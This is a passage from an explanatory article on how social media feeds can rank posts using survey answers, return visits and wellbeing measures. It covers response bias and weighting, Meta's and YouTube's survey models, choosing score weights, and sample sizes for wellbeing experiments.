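If someone sets the weight for caring to 1 and the weight for achievement to −0.5, a post that scores 4 for caring and 2 for achievement gets 4 − 1 = 3. It ranks above a post that scores 2 for caring and 0 for achievement, which gets 2.

The researchers tested whether people could recognise a feed re-ranked for their values. They ranked posts from 141 people's X feeds by one value that was important to each person according to the questionnaire, then showed them this feed beside X's version. People picked out the re-ranked feed 76.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They did well when the feed was ranked for caring (89.7%) and no better than chance when it was ranked for avoiding upsetting others (47.1%). In a second experiment, 250 people used the sliders. Those who moved one slider recognised the re-ranked feed 72.6% of the time, and those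 who moved more did so 61.5% of the time.

People can recognise a feed without wanting it, and neither experiment tested whether they preferred the new ranking. A more basic problem is that people may not want their feed to reflect the values they hold in general. A nurse who cares for people all day may want only jokes in the evening. Among the 47 people free to move all 19 sliders, the average correlation between their settings and their questionnaire answers was only 0.39, even though they were asked to build a feed that matched their values. A platform that took its weights from the questionnaire would therefore often get them wrong. The sliders are more direct, but some people found 19 of them overwhelming, and moving a slider labelled "Tradition" may take no more thought than tapping "show me more".

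### When the satisfied answer more often

Most people don't answer surveys, whatever the question. Users of a Google recommender system answered about 2% of them, according to *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, by Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues. At that rate, a team has to show about 50,000 surveys to get 1,000 answers. Surveys outside the feed may do no better. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) reports an average response rate of 0.75% for online surveys, and notes that emailed surveys usually get fewer responses than those inside a product.

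Having few answers makes an estimate noisy, and more surveys can fix that. They can't fix the bias that arises when some people are more willing to answer than others. Christakopoulou and colleagues found that response rates were higher where satisfaction was higher. Suppose that 60% of 1,000 users are satisfied, and that satisfied users are five times as likely to answer:

| | Users | Share who answer | Answers |
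|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 600 | 10% | 60 |
| Not satisfied | 400 | 2% | 8 |

Of the survey's 68 answers, 60 are favourable, which gives a satisfaction rate of 88%. Surveying a million users would give the same 88% with a smaller margin of error.

*User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) points out that the bias can also distort a comparison between two feeds, even if the platform assigns users to them at random. Suppose a new ranking leaves 60% of users satisfied, as before, but discourages dissatisfied users so much that only 1% of them answer the survey. The survey now gets 60 favourable answers and 4 unfavourable ones, so satisfaction appears to rise from 88% to 94%.

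The usual correction weights each answer by 1 divided by the chance that a user of that kind would answer. A satisfied user's answer then counts 10 times and a dissatisfied user's 50 times. The weighted totals are 600 satisfied and 400 dissatisfied, which gives the correct satisfaction rate of 60%.

But no platform knows how likely people are to answer given how satisfied they are, as this calculation assumed. A platform has to predict the chance of answering from what it can observe. At TikTok, one of the most useful predictors is how many surveys a person has answered before, according to Yu and colleagues. Suppose the 1,000 users are half regulars and half occasional visitors. Of the regulars, 90% are satisfied and 10% answer, whatever their opinion. Of the occasional visitors, 30% are satisfied and 2% answer, again whatever their opinion. The platform gets 50 answers from regulars, 45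 of them favourable, and 10 from occasional visitors, 3 of them favourable. The raw result is 48 out of 60, or 80%. Weighting each regular's answer by 10 and each occasional visitor's by 50 gives (450 + 150) out of 1,000, or 60% again.

This works because, within each group, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to answer. In general, the correction depends on this being true among users who look the same in the platform's data. It also depends on every kind of user having some chance of answering, since weighting can't account for people who never do. If satisfied and dissatisfied users look identical in the data, as they might in the first example, the platform predicts the same 6.8% chance of answering for everyone. Every answer then gets the same weight, and the estimate stays at 88%.

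Large weights also make the result sensitive to individual answers. In the example with two groups, ten occasional visitors stand in for 500, so if one of them changes their mind, the result moves by 5 percentage points. Christakopoulou and colleagues therefore capped the weights, accepting some remaining bias. A cap of 30 in this example would give 67.5%, between the raw figure and the true one. In live tests, recommendations based on their weighted model led to fewer dissatisfying experiences overall, and the improvement was greater among users who seldom answered surveys. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that all of the bias was gone.

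A platform can check whether weighting its survey corrects for users who don't answer by offering a random sample enough money that nearly all of them do. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) reports that very few readers of POPROX, a news recommender for research, filled in its weekly surveys, and that its team was considering incentives. If 60% of the paid sample are satisfied but the weighted survey still gives 80%, unhappy users are less likely to answer the regular survey for reasons that the platform's data do not capture.

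## Turning survey answers into a ranking score

Even an unbiased survey covers only a tiny share of what people watch, while a feed has to score every candidate post for every user. Platforms therefore use the answers they have to train a model to predict how everyone else would answer, and add its predictions to the ranking score. It is hard to tell whether the model has learned anything that clicks didn't already show, and to decide how much weight to give its predictions.

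### Predicting answers that nobody gave

Each surveyed view gives the model one training example, which pairs the user's answer with what the platform knew about the user and the video. The model learns patterns from these examples and uses them to predict answers for views the platform never surveyed. If people who finish woodworking videos usually say they want more of them, the model will predict the same answer for a similar user who has never seen a survey.

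*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes the basic difficulty as combining plentiful records of behaviour with scarce but higher-quality survey answers. YouTube did not show creators the survey results for their own videos because a single video often had too few answers, according to Social Media Today's *YouTube provides new overview of how its video recommendation systems work*.

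The predictions are also fairly weak. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, so they explained about 4% of the variation in those answers. Such predictions can still improve a feed on average over many posts, but they are unreliable for any single post. Several platforms had also found that a model's accuracy varied by subject, for example between cats and politics, so they might need extra surveys on the subjects it predicted poorly.

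The model also needs answers about videos that people disliked. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey at Meta that appeared at random, regardless of whether the user had watched a video, responded to it or skipped it. If a platform surveyed only people who finished a video, its model would learn little about why others left.

### Facebook's interest survey

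In January 2026, Meta published an unusually detailed account of such a system, the User True Interest Survey model for Facebook Reels. Meta trains the model on answers to the daily question about how well a video matches the user's interests, after weighting the answers to correct for uneven sampling and for people who don't respond. It also reduces the five-point scale to a yes or no, which removes some noise but loses the difference between a good match and a perfect one.

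The survey model is a small layer on top of Facebook's main ranking model, which predicts actions such as likes. The layer takes in those predictions, along with information about the video and the user's behaviour and apparent interests, and estimates the chance that the user would answer yes to the survey. The survey collects thousands of answers a day, which is probably too few to train a large ranking model from scratch but may be enough to learn how to combine the main model's predictions.

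The estimate affects the feed at two stages. In the final ranking, it is one of the terms in the score, so videos with a high estimate get a modest boost and those with a low one drop. Earlier, Meta uses it to revise its profile of each user's interests and to find more candidate videos that fit them. The early stage matters because the final score can only reorder videos the system has already found. If the candidates include no astronomy videos, giving the survey more weight in the score won't add one.

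Meta's new survey model recognises users' interests better than its old rules did. Its precision, the share of the videos marked as a match that users agreed were one, is 63.2%, compared with 48.3% for the old rules. Accuracy, the share of all videos classified correctly, rose from 59.5% to 71.5%. Social Media Today wrote that the match with users' true interests had risen from 48.3% to more than 70%, but it seems to have compared the old rules' precision with the new model's accuracy.

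Meta's percentages imply that about 393 of every 1,000 surveyed videos were real matches, which makes it possible to work out the approximate counts:

| Per 1,000 surveyed videos | Old rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Marked as a match, correctly | 178 | 260 |
| Marked as a match, wrongly | 191 | 151 |
| Real matches missed | 215 | 133 |
| Precision | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 71.5% |

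The old rules were less accurate than a program that never marked anything as a match, which would be right about 607 times in 1,000. The survey model improves on those rules, but they were a weak starting point, and more than a third of the matches it finds are still wrong. Meta also compares the model with the old rules rather than with the main ranker's predictions, so we can't tell from these figures how much the survey itself added.

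Meta then ran live tests on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. These are relative changes, so if 39% of videos got a high rating before, about 41% would afterward. Still, the ratings came from users, which makes them much better evidence than the model's own predictions.

Other tests found smaller effects. Bakhshi and colleagues trained a model on a different question, about whether the user was likely to come back for similar posts, and they give the exact rule for using its prediction, p:

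- if p is above 0.76, add a fixed bonus α to the score
- if p is below 0.38, subtract β × (0.38 − p)
- otherwise, leave the score alone

With illustrative values of α = 0.05 and β = 0.5, a video with p = 0.8 gains 0.05, one with p = 0.6 is unchanged, and one with p = 0.2 loses 0.09. Leaving the middle band alone keeps uncertain predictions from reshuffling the feed. The researchers set the upper threshold so that 80% of boosted videos would deserve the boost, and the lower one so that 60% of demoted videos would deserve the demotion. Two in five demotions would be mistakes, which matters to the videos' creators.

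In a 14-day test, likes rose by about 0.17%, skips fell by 0.19% and taps on "not interested" fell by 2.6%. Yu and colleagues report effects of a similar size after the launch of the TikTok model trained on whether videos were suitable for the app, with user reports falling by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%. Adding a survey term to a mature ranking system will probably change such measures by a few percent at most.

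### What YouTube and other platforms have disclosed

YouTube has used predicted survey answers for years. According to Arab News, an early version promoted videos that people would rank among the best they had watched recently, to avoid the bad feeling that comes from hours of uninspired viewing. The company's current help page, *How YouTube recommendations work*, lists satisfaction surveys beside likes, dislikes and "not interested" taps. Its advice to creators, *Understand your content performance for YouTube's recommendation system*, sorts the signals into appeal (did people choose the video?), engagement (did they keep watching?) and satisfaction (did they enjoy it?). Readers can't tell from a signal's place on that list how much it counts.

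Most platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe used surveys about individual posts, but the practice may be less common elsewhere. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, whose commentary also covers small platforms such as Sparkable, calls the use of surveys in recommendation "far from pervasive".

Workshop participants also described signals that don't involve surveys. Most large platforms use paid raters, or models that detect problems such as clickbait, to score posts for quality. They accept some loss of engagement to show better posts. Some also favour posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. An internal Facebook study found that comments that drew responses from a politically mixed audience tended to be much better than comments that drew responses from only one side.

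The loss of engagement can be temporary. YouTube demoted videos it considered trashy or tabloid-style, and watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks. By three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook did the reverse, giving a random group of users a feed with fewer quality terms. After a month they saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. In both cases, a two-week test would have misled even a company that cared only about activity.

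Ranking by predicted survey answers can also change which kinds of post spread. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook began ranking political content partly by whether it predicted people would find a post worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

Negative feedback can serve some of the same purpose as survey answers, even though it is rare. Facebook users gave negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. But when the company trained a model on light negative feedback, such as taps on the X in the corner of a post, and used the model's predictions in ranking, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3% and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%.

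### Learning what behaviour means from one trusted signal

A platform can also use a rare but clear response to work out how well each common behaviour indicates what users value. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, did this with tweets that Twitter recommended in notifications. Their clear response was a tap on the "See less often" button, because they assumed that users never tap it on a tweet they value.

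Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all notifications are unwanted and that users tap the button to dismiss 1% of all notifications. Because they dismiss only unwanted notifications, they dismiss 2% of those. If users dismissed 0.1% of the tweets they retweeted, then 0.1/2, or 5%, of those tweets were unwanted, and users valued the other 95%.

That calculation works only if users are equally likely to dismiss an unwanted tweet whatever else they have done with it. But people often open a tweet to see what it is before dismissing it. If they dismissed 3% of the tweets they opened, the calculation would give an impossible 3/2, or 150%, as the share of opened tweets that were unwanted. When the researchers tried a simple version like this on three days of Twitter data, they got a negative probability of value for nearly every behaviour.

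They fixed the problem by letting the dismissal rate depend on whether the user had opened or clicked on the notification. If users dismiss 9% of the unwanted tweets they open, then 3/9, or a third, of opened tweets are unwanted. Starting from an assumed 50% chance that a user values a tweet, the full model gave these estimates:

| What the user did | Chance they valued the tweet |
|---|---|
| Clicked the notification inside the app | 65% |
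| Opened it from the phone's home screen | 69% |
| Watched the video | 77% |
| Clicked a link | 84% |
| Replied | 93% |
| Stayed on the tweet for over 12 seconds | 95% |

The model can also use combinations of behaviours. A long stay in the app after opening a notification from the home screen puts the chance at 91%. A long stay after a click inside the app puts it at only 64%, since the user was already there and may have stayed for something else. An ordinary weighted sum gives the long stay the same weight in both cases.

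The method relies on rough assumptions. To estimate how people treat unwanted tweets, the researchers used notifications Twitter had sent at random, assuming that users valued none of them. They compared these with notifications chosen by an algorithm, assuming that users valued half of them. But people must sometimes like a random tweet, and an algorithm trained to get clicks will get more of them for reasons other than value, as the researchers acknowledge.

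A more basic problem is that the method finds posts people don't want to dismiss, which may not be the posts they would choose on reflection. The model treats a reply as strong evidence of value, yet Epstein and colleagues found that people on X also replied to posts that went against their values. Someone enjoying an argument, or gossip they will later regret reading, will not tap "See less often". Milli, Belli and Hardt suggest checking the estimates against survey answers, but they test only whether the estimates put the behaviours in a sensible order.

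A more reflective survey answer could serve as the trusted signal instead, though a platform would have far fewer survey answers than button taps. People also sometimes report or dismiss posts to hurt an opponent's reach, which is harder to do in a survey because the platform picks the posts.

### Choosing the weight

Once a platform has a prediction it trusts, it has to decide how much it should count. For the four imaginary posts from the start, let w be the weight on the survey:

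score = (1 − w) × chance of engagement + w × chance of "I want more of this"

The table gives each post's score, rounded, with its place in brackets.

| Post | w = 0 | w = 0.2 | w = 0.35 | w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political quarrel | 0.60 (1) | 0.52 (1) | 0.46 (3) | 0.40 (4) |
| Gossip clip | 0.50 (2) | 0.47 (2) | 0.45 (4) | 0.43 (3) |
| Cooking lesson | 0.35 (3) | 0.42 (3) | 0.47 (2) | 0.53 (2) |
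| Friend's news | 0.30 (4) | 0.41 (4) | 0.49 (1) | 0.58 (1) |

With a survey weight of 0.2, every score changes but the order doesn't. A company could truthfully announce that surveys make up a fifth of its ranking score while this user's feed stayed the same. At 0.35, the friend's news and the cooking lesson move to the top, and at 0.5 the order fully matches the user's stated preferences.

If the user reads two posts and leaves, as before, there are only three possible results:

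| Weight | Posts the user reads | Expected engagements | Expected answers of "I want more" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.29 | Quarrel, gossip | 1.10 | 0.55 |
| 0.29 to 0.33 | Quarrel, friend's news | 0.90 | 1.05 |
| Above 0.33 | Friend's news, cooking | 0.65 | 1.55 |

Replacing the gossip with the friend's news loses 0.20 engagements and gains 0.50 answers, or 2.5 answers for each engagement lost. Replacing the quarrel with the cooking lesson gains only 2 for each. The feed makes a swap only if it gains more than (1 − w)/w answers per engagement lost, where w is the weight. At w = 0.2 this minimum is 4, so the feed makes neither swap. At 0.3 it is about 2.3, so the feed makes only the first, and at 0.35 it is about 1.9, so the feed makes both.

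A platform can run experiments to fill in a table like this for its real feed, but someone still has to choose a row by deciding whether one engagement is worth two wanted posts or four. It is best to decide this before the results come in, then test several weights and pick the one that fits. Otherwise, it's tempting to pick whichever weight loses the company nothing and call it the best balance.

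Platforms often try to avoid the question by looking for the weights that bring the most users back in the long run. Cunningham and colleagues report that this is hard because it takes many large, long experiments, and ordinary usage data give biased estimates. Even with perfect data, the platform would still be making a value judgement that return visits are what matters.

*CLEAR* (2026) describes an Instagram system that connects recommended videos to interests users have declared in words. Users liked 11.55% of the Reels that matched a declared interest and 9.90% of the others. They also tapped controls to ask for more, rather than less, about twice as often on the matching videos. But they spent about 10% less time on each matching video and were slightly more likely to skip it within three seconds. Whether to show more of these videos is therefore a judgement about whether likes and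 requests matter more than time spent. The comparison isn't a randomised experiment, so the videos may have differed in other ways, such as length.

The effect of a given w can also vary greatly with how spread out the predictions are. A model with little information tends to keep its predictions close to the average. Suppose it moves each prediction only a fifth of the way from the average of the four answers, 0.525, to the true figure. It then predicts 0.46 for the quarrel and 0.59 for the friend's news, instead of 0.20 and 0.85. At w = 0.5, the feed is back in engagement order, and only a weight above 0.77 produces the full stated order. So teams should judge a weight by how much it changes the feed, and check it again whenever they retrain the model.

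The weight can also vary by subject. In 2021, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts, and two other platforms at the workshop used different rankings for political and health content.

### How a survey term can go wrong

A survey model can end up ranking posts the same way as the engagement model. This happens if its only input is predicted engagement and people generally want more of what they engage with. It will then predict the most favourable answer for the quarrel and the least favourable for the friend's news, whatever this user thinks of them. Since both parts of the score put the posts in the same order, changing w doesn't change the ranking.

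Real models have more inputs and can learn, for example, that a long watch means less when the user is also likely to hide the video. But both Meta models rely on existing engagement predictions, so the risk applies to them. Bakhshi and colleagues found that people's survey answers shared little information with any single engagement signal. This is a good reason to run surveys, but a model that predicts the answers mainly from engagement may miss what engagement doesn't capture. The 5.2% rise in engagement on Reels could mean either that the model found videos people wanted or that it favoured engaging ones. A better check is to compare surveyed videos with the same predicted engagement and see whether those with higher survey predictions got better answers.

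Ranking also tends to move the posts that the model overrates to the top. Suppose a user has 1,000 candidate posts, with a 90% chance of wanting each of 10 posts and a 40% chance of wanting each of the other 990. The model estimates these chances correctly, except that it gives 5% of the ordinary posts a 95% chance. About 50 overrated posts then rank above the 10 good ones. The top ten posts are all overrated, even though the model scores roughly 95% of the candidates correctly. Creators can make this worse by copying whatever features the model overrates.

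The platform can catch the problem by continuing to survey users about randomly chosen post views after launch, then comparing predicted and actual answers for the posts that now rank highest. Capping the boost, as the fixed bonus in Bakhshi and colleagues' rule does, also limits the damage, because a badly overrated post gains no more than one that just passes the threshold.

The easiest mistake to overlook is misdescribing what the score predicts. Meta asks users how well a video matches their interests, calls the answer their "true interest", and describes the model's output as the chance that they are satisfied. These are different things, and none of them is a reflective preference. A model that accurately predicts interest will recommend more celebrity feuds to someone who finds them interesting but wishes they watched fewer. According to Search Engine Journal, YouTube's staff describe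 the somewhat more ambitious aim of learning how viewers feel about the time they spend.

A platform that wants to claim it ranks for reflective preferences should ask users about them directly. It could keep the quick interest question for training the model, and ask a smaller group the next day which videos they would choose again. If interest ratings rise after a ranking change and the next-day answers don't improve, the feed has become better at matching people's tastes but no closer to what they want on reflection.

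## Using return visits as evidence of lasting value

A platform might be able to learn what its users value without surveys, by tracking whether they come back. Autoplay shows users the next clip unless they stop it, but they have to open the app themselves. In Raghavan and co-authors' model, impulse can keep someone in a session, but only system 2 decides whether to start one. Cunningham and colleagues similarly say that retention metrics, such as daily active users and sessions, measure "the active choice to use the platform".

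Companies already care about retention for commercial reasons. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), which reports a live test on 24 million users, notes that sustained use typically brings more growth and revenue than short-term interactions. According to the Integrity Institute's *Ranking by Engagement*, long-run retention is the metric platform leaders care about most, and they would generally give up a lot of engagement for a small increase in retention. But the institute also reports that ranking by engagement consistently raises retention, so high retention can't show that an engagement-ranked feed is good for its users unless the platform can tell why they return.

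### Separating lasting influence from fleeting influence

*System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) tries to infer lasting value using only the timing of visits and the content of each session. It assumes that a session that leaves someone craving more makes them likely to return soon, while a valuable one increases their chance of returning over a long period.

They model visits as a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the chance of further events, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. A user's visit rate at any moment is

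visit rate = μ + Σ (α₁β₁e^(−β₁t) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂t))

The sum covers all past visits, and t is the time since each one. μ is the rate at which the user would visit anyway. α₁ is the expected number of extra visits that a session's moreishness directly triggers, and β₁ is how quickly that influence fades. α₂ and β₂ are the same quantities for the session's utility. The model requires β₁ to be larger than β₂, so the influence of moreishness fades faster than that of utility.

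Suppose, with invented numbers, that the influence of moreishness lasts 6 hours on average and that of utility lasts 10 days. A gossip session has α₁ = 0.4 and α₂ = 0.1, and a session of friends' news has the reverse. The extra visits that they directly trigger are:

| Per 100 sessions | Within a day | Over the next 29 days |
|---|---|---|
| Gossip | 40 | 9 |
| Friends' news | 14 | 34 |

Over the month, the two kinds of session lead to almost the same number of return visits. A platform that counted only next-day visits would rate gossip sessions about three times as valuable as the other kind.

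The model describes each post by a list of numbers and each user by two such lists, one for what tempts them and one for what they value. The better a session's posts match a list, the larger the corresponding α. The platform estimates both user lists from past visits, then ranks posts by how well they match the list for what the user values. It may use clicks and watch time to help describe the posts, but not to estimate the user's lists.

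Agarwal and colleagues prove that, given enough visits, a platform can recover both lists and both rates of fading. The proof requires the two rates to differ and the sessions to vary enough in content. It also requires that what the feed shows does not depend on when the user visited before. Real feeds will often break this last condition, for example by showing a user who has been away for a week the best of what they missed.

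All of the paper's tests use synthetic data generated from the model itself. The method estimated a simulated user's lists well when β₁ was 4 and β₂ was 1, and very badly when the two were equal. Ranking by the estimated value list gave the simulated user the highest possible utility. Ranking by temptation and value together gave about half as much, even when the two conflicted only slightly.

One of these tests used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each, or about a million visits by one user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would need about 280 years to make that many visits. The researchers suggest pooling data from similar users, which would help but would also obscure the differences between them.

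The tests therefore show that the method works if people behave as the model assumes, but they can't show that lasting influence is a sign of value. The paper cites evidence that utility and long-term retention go together, and its authors expect return visits to be a better guide than engagement even if the model is only roughly right. That seems plausible, but they say they don't model long-term addictive behaviour, which is a serious omission because habits also last. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, when people cut their use, about a third of the reduction persisted over the following three weeks. A platform that fitted this model to habitual users would probably mistake much of their habit for utility, and then rank for whatever had formed the habit.

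### Asking people if they will return

In a survey on a large video feed, Bakhshi and colleagues asked users to rate how likely they were to come back to the platform for similar posts, from "very unlikely" to "very likely". They collected 63,708 answers across 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025, and ran two other surveys for comparison.

The researchers first trained a model to predict whether a user would return the next day. It used 28 days of past engagement, activity on the same day, what the user did with the video, and facts about the user and the video. They then added the answer to one survey question at a time:

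| Information used | Accuracy, all users | AUC, all users | Accuracy, users with little history | AUC, users with little history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement and other data | 78.0% | 0.830 | 73.0% | 0.630 |
| Plus "likely to return" | 83.0% | 0.860 | 76.0% | 0.700 |
| Plus "worth your time" | 78.0% | 0.828 | 73.2% | 0.632 |
| Plus "matches your interests" | 78.2% | 0.838 | 73.1% | 0.635 |

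AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen user who returned than to one who didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The question about returning clearly improved the predictions. Among users with little history, answering "very likely" raised the predicted chance of return by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, share or comment.

Unsurprisingly, people who say they will come back are more likely to do so. But the "worth your time" answers did not detectably improve predictions of who returned, and they should have helped at least a little if people came back mainly because their time had been well spent. One video may be too small a part of someone's day to affect whether they return. In that case, the "likely to return" answers may reflect people's plans for the whole app rather than their opinion of that video, which would make them less useful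 for ranking videos.

In the 14-day live test, which used predicted answers to adjust the ranking, sessions per user rose by 0.030% (95% confidence interval 0.004% to 0.056%). The paper also calls these changes percentage points, which makes no sense for a count of sessions. For someone who opens the app ten times a day, the increase is about one extra visit every 11 months. That may well be worth having on a platform with a billion users, but it is very weak evidence that any of them is better off. Reports of bad content fell by 1.36% and negative feedback by about 1.5%, and these larger changes are better evidence that users preferred the new ranking.

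Bakhshi and colleagues called the improvements "substantial" in an October 2025 preprint. In the published version, they dropped that word and stated that the results do not establish longer-run value to users.

### Why people return to feeds they would rather leave

Return visits are good evidence of lasting value only if people open an app deliberately, and often they don't. *Disrupting Digital Habits Among Danish Adolescence* describes an experiment with 269 teenagers aged 13 to 17. After two weeks of normal use, they met one of three obstacles whenever they opened a social media app: a prompt to reflect, a request to plan how they would use it, or a short wait. The wait cut their daily use by 38.0% and planning cut it by 33.8%, while the prompt to reflect made no significant difference. Teenagers who had to wait or plan also tried to open the apps less often and gave up more often when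 they met the obstacle. Someone who gives up because of a short wait probably had little reason to open the app.

These figures compare each group with its own first two weeks, so some of the drop could have happened anyway. But use did not fall significantly in the group with the reflection prompt, which makes this explanation less likely. Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues (2024) found something similar among people who had chosen to install *one sec*, an app that adds such a delay. Over time, these users tried to open the apps they had selected less often, but continued past the delay in a larger share of their attempts.

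The Danish teenagers also had fewer but longer sessions. The wait would look like a failure if judged by sessions per user, the measure in Meta's live test, even though the teenagers seem to have had more reason for the visits they still made.

Whether ranking for retention discourages long sessions depends partly on whether people get tired of a feed. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models users who visit more often when content is useful but lose interest after extended use. A platform that kept these users too long would lose visits later, so ranking for retention would discourage overly long sessions. If long sessions mainly strengthen a habit, ranking for retention would encourage them. Both probably happen, to different users or at different times.

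Notifications can also bring people back without any improvement in the feed. Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) calls them "one of the most powerful tools for bringing people back to Instagram". The predictions in Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system* include how likely a user is to open the app after receiving a notification. A team testing a new ranking should therefore keep notifications the same in both groups and separately count the visits that no notification prompted.

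Some people return to an app because their friends are there, so their visits don't show that they are glad it exists. In a study by Bursztyn and colleagues, many college students who used TikTok would have paid for everyone on campus to leave it together.

### Telling two daily users apart

Suppose two people open the same app every evening for a year. One enjoys hearing from friends and would happily do it all again. The other has resolved several times to stop. Every measure of retention gives the two the same score, but other observations can help to distinguish them:

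| Observation | Glad to return | Trying to stop | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily time limit | Sets none, or seldom reaches it | Sets one and often overrides it | Some people set a limit because a prompt suggested it |
| Uninstalling | Rarely, and for practical reasons | Deletes the app, then reinstalls it | People also delete apps to free up space |
| Rating the next day | Glad they visited | Wishes they hadn't | Few people answer, and some give the answer that flatters them |

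We learn more about whether a user is trying to stop when they have set a limit than when they haven't. Suppose 300 of 1,000 daily users are trying to stop, and 40% of them set a limit without prompting, compared with 10% of the other 700. Of the 190 people with limits, 120 (63%) are trying to stop. But most of the 300 who are trying to stop have no limit, and these 180 people make up 22% of the 810 users without one.

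Uninstalling is a stronger sign, especially if it happens repeatedly, but standard measures can miss it. Someone who deletes the app on the 3rd of the month, then gives in and reinstalls it on the 10th, still counts as a monthly active user.

The delayed rating is the most direct of the three. A platform could ask a random sample of people whether they are glad they opened the app yesterday, which is a question about the visit rather than any one post. It should also contact some people who haven't come back, or it will miss those who have managed to quit. This method still requires surveys, but it needs far fewer answers than training a ranking model would, because the platform only has to learn whether a change that increases visits also increases the number of visits people are glad they made.

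Even this question would not identify someone who is glad they visited the app, because they would otherwise have missed an invitation, but who wishes nobody used it. To find such people, a platform has to ask what they would want if their friends left too.

### Next-day and multi-month retention

Next-day return is a convenient measure because results arrive quickly and data is plentiful. But it is weak evidence of lasting value for the heaviest users, who will almost certainly open the app tomorrow whatever they see today. It also favours content whose influence fades fast, like the gossip in the earlier example.

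Longer tests can reverse the results of shorter ones. A data science team at Facebook sent some users only a few notifications for a year. Their usage fell at first, then slowly recovered, and by the end was higher than before, according to *Analytics at Meta* (2023). The team reports that satisfaction rose too. This is some of the better evidence for using long-run retention as a sign of lasting value, because usage and satisfaction moved together once people had time to adjust. The result of Facebook's test of a feed with fewer quality terms also reversed between one month and two years.

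Long-run retention is very hard to use for ranking individual posts. Someone who sees 100 posts a day sees about 9,000 in three months, and the platform has only one outcome for all of them, whether that person stayed or left. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes the data on return visits as sparse, delayed and only partly attributable to any one recommendation. It looks instead for behaviour within a session that tends to come before a lasting increase in use, so that the platform can rank for that behaviour. The paper counts an increase as lasting if someone who was active on no more than one day in each of the previous two weeks is then active on at least three days in each of the next two.

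This makes the problem manageable, but the platform is again ranking for engagement, though it has chosen the actions better. Those actions may also result from growing interest rather than cause it, in which case encouraging them won't bring users back.

Long-run retention is therefore more useful for comparing whole feeds than for scoring posts. A platform can randomly assign users to two rankings for six months or more, compare their retention, and ask a sample from each group whether they are glad they visited. It can't safely replace this long test with a survey question that predicts whether users will return tomorrow. Platforms at a workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues had found that some predicted survey answers correlated with long-term retention and others did not, depending on the wording and the time scale.

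## Ranking for measured wellbeing

Someone can be glad each day that they opened an app and, after six months, still be lonelier or more tired than they would have been without it. To find out whether this is happening, a platform has to decide which part of its users' lives to measure and track how that part is going.

### Four things called wellbeing

Researchers use the word "wellbeing" for at least four things, and one feed could push them in different directions:

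| Kind of wellbeing | What it means | A feed that might raise it | What the same feed might lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood | How often someone feels happy, calm, sad or anxious | Funny clips until midnight | Health, through lost sleep |
| Life satisfaction | Someone's overall judgement of how their life is going | Lessons towards a hard qualification | Mood, while they are studying |
| Mental health | Few symptoms of conditions such as anxiety and depression | Fewer distressing news stories | Knowledge of the world |
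| A list of goods | Friendship, knowledge, health and other things that count even when they are unpleasant | Detailed reporting on a war | Mood |

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) found experimental evidence of such a conflict in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*. They paid people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. These people reported higher wellbeing when asked about their feelings and their lives, but they knew less about the news. That is a mixed result for anyone who thinks being informed is part of a good life.

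A single scale can also combine several kinds of wellbeing. The WHO-5, a common five-question index, covers how often people have felt cheerful, calm and active, woken up rested, and had days full of things that interest them. If a feed cheers people up in the evening but keeps them awake at night, their cheerfulness score rises, their rest score falls, and the total may not change.

### The arithmetic of small effects

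Even after choosing a scale, a platform can't use it to score individual posts. The WHO-5 covers two weeks and other surveys cover four, so a single result can cover thousands of posts, as with long-run retention. A person's answers also depend on their job, health and the weather, and the platform has to ask for them, whereas it can record return visits without asking.

A platform can still compare two whole feeds, if it surveys enough people. Suppose it assigns n people at random to each feed. The difference between the two group averages then has a standard error of √(2/n) SD, which is roughly how far chance alone tends to move it. At the usual 5% level, a difference counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of getting such a result, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. Rearranging gives:

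people needed in each group = 2 × (2.8 / effect in SD)²

For an effect of 0.04 SD, that is 2 × 70², or 9,800 people in each group. Halving the effect quadruples the number:

| True effect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.15 SD | About 700 |
| 0.09 SD | About 1,900 |
| 0.06 SD | About 4,400 |
| 0.04 SD | 9,800 |
| 0.02 SD | 39,200 |
| 0.004 SD | 980,000 |

The last row roughly describes what would happen if a team changed a tenth of a feed and the whole feed had an effect of 0.04 SD on wellbeing. Most ranking changes are smaller than that.

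At the 2% response rate that Google had for one of its recommenders, a platform would have to invite 490,000 people per group to get 9,800 completed surveys. If it also surveys the same people before the change, and their earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier answers cuts the required number by about half. Large platforms could run surveys this large a few times a year, but hardly anyone else could.

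### What happens when people leave

An effect of 0.04 SD is about what people gain from leaving Instagram altogether. In the 2018 experiment, four weeks without Facebook raised an index of subjective wellbeing by 0.09 SD. A much larger pair of experiments found smaller effects.

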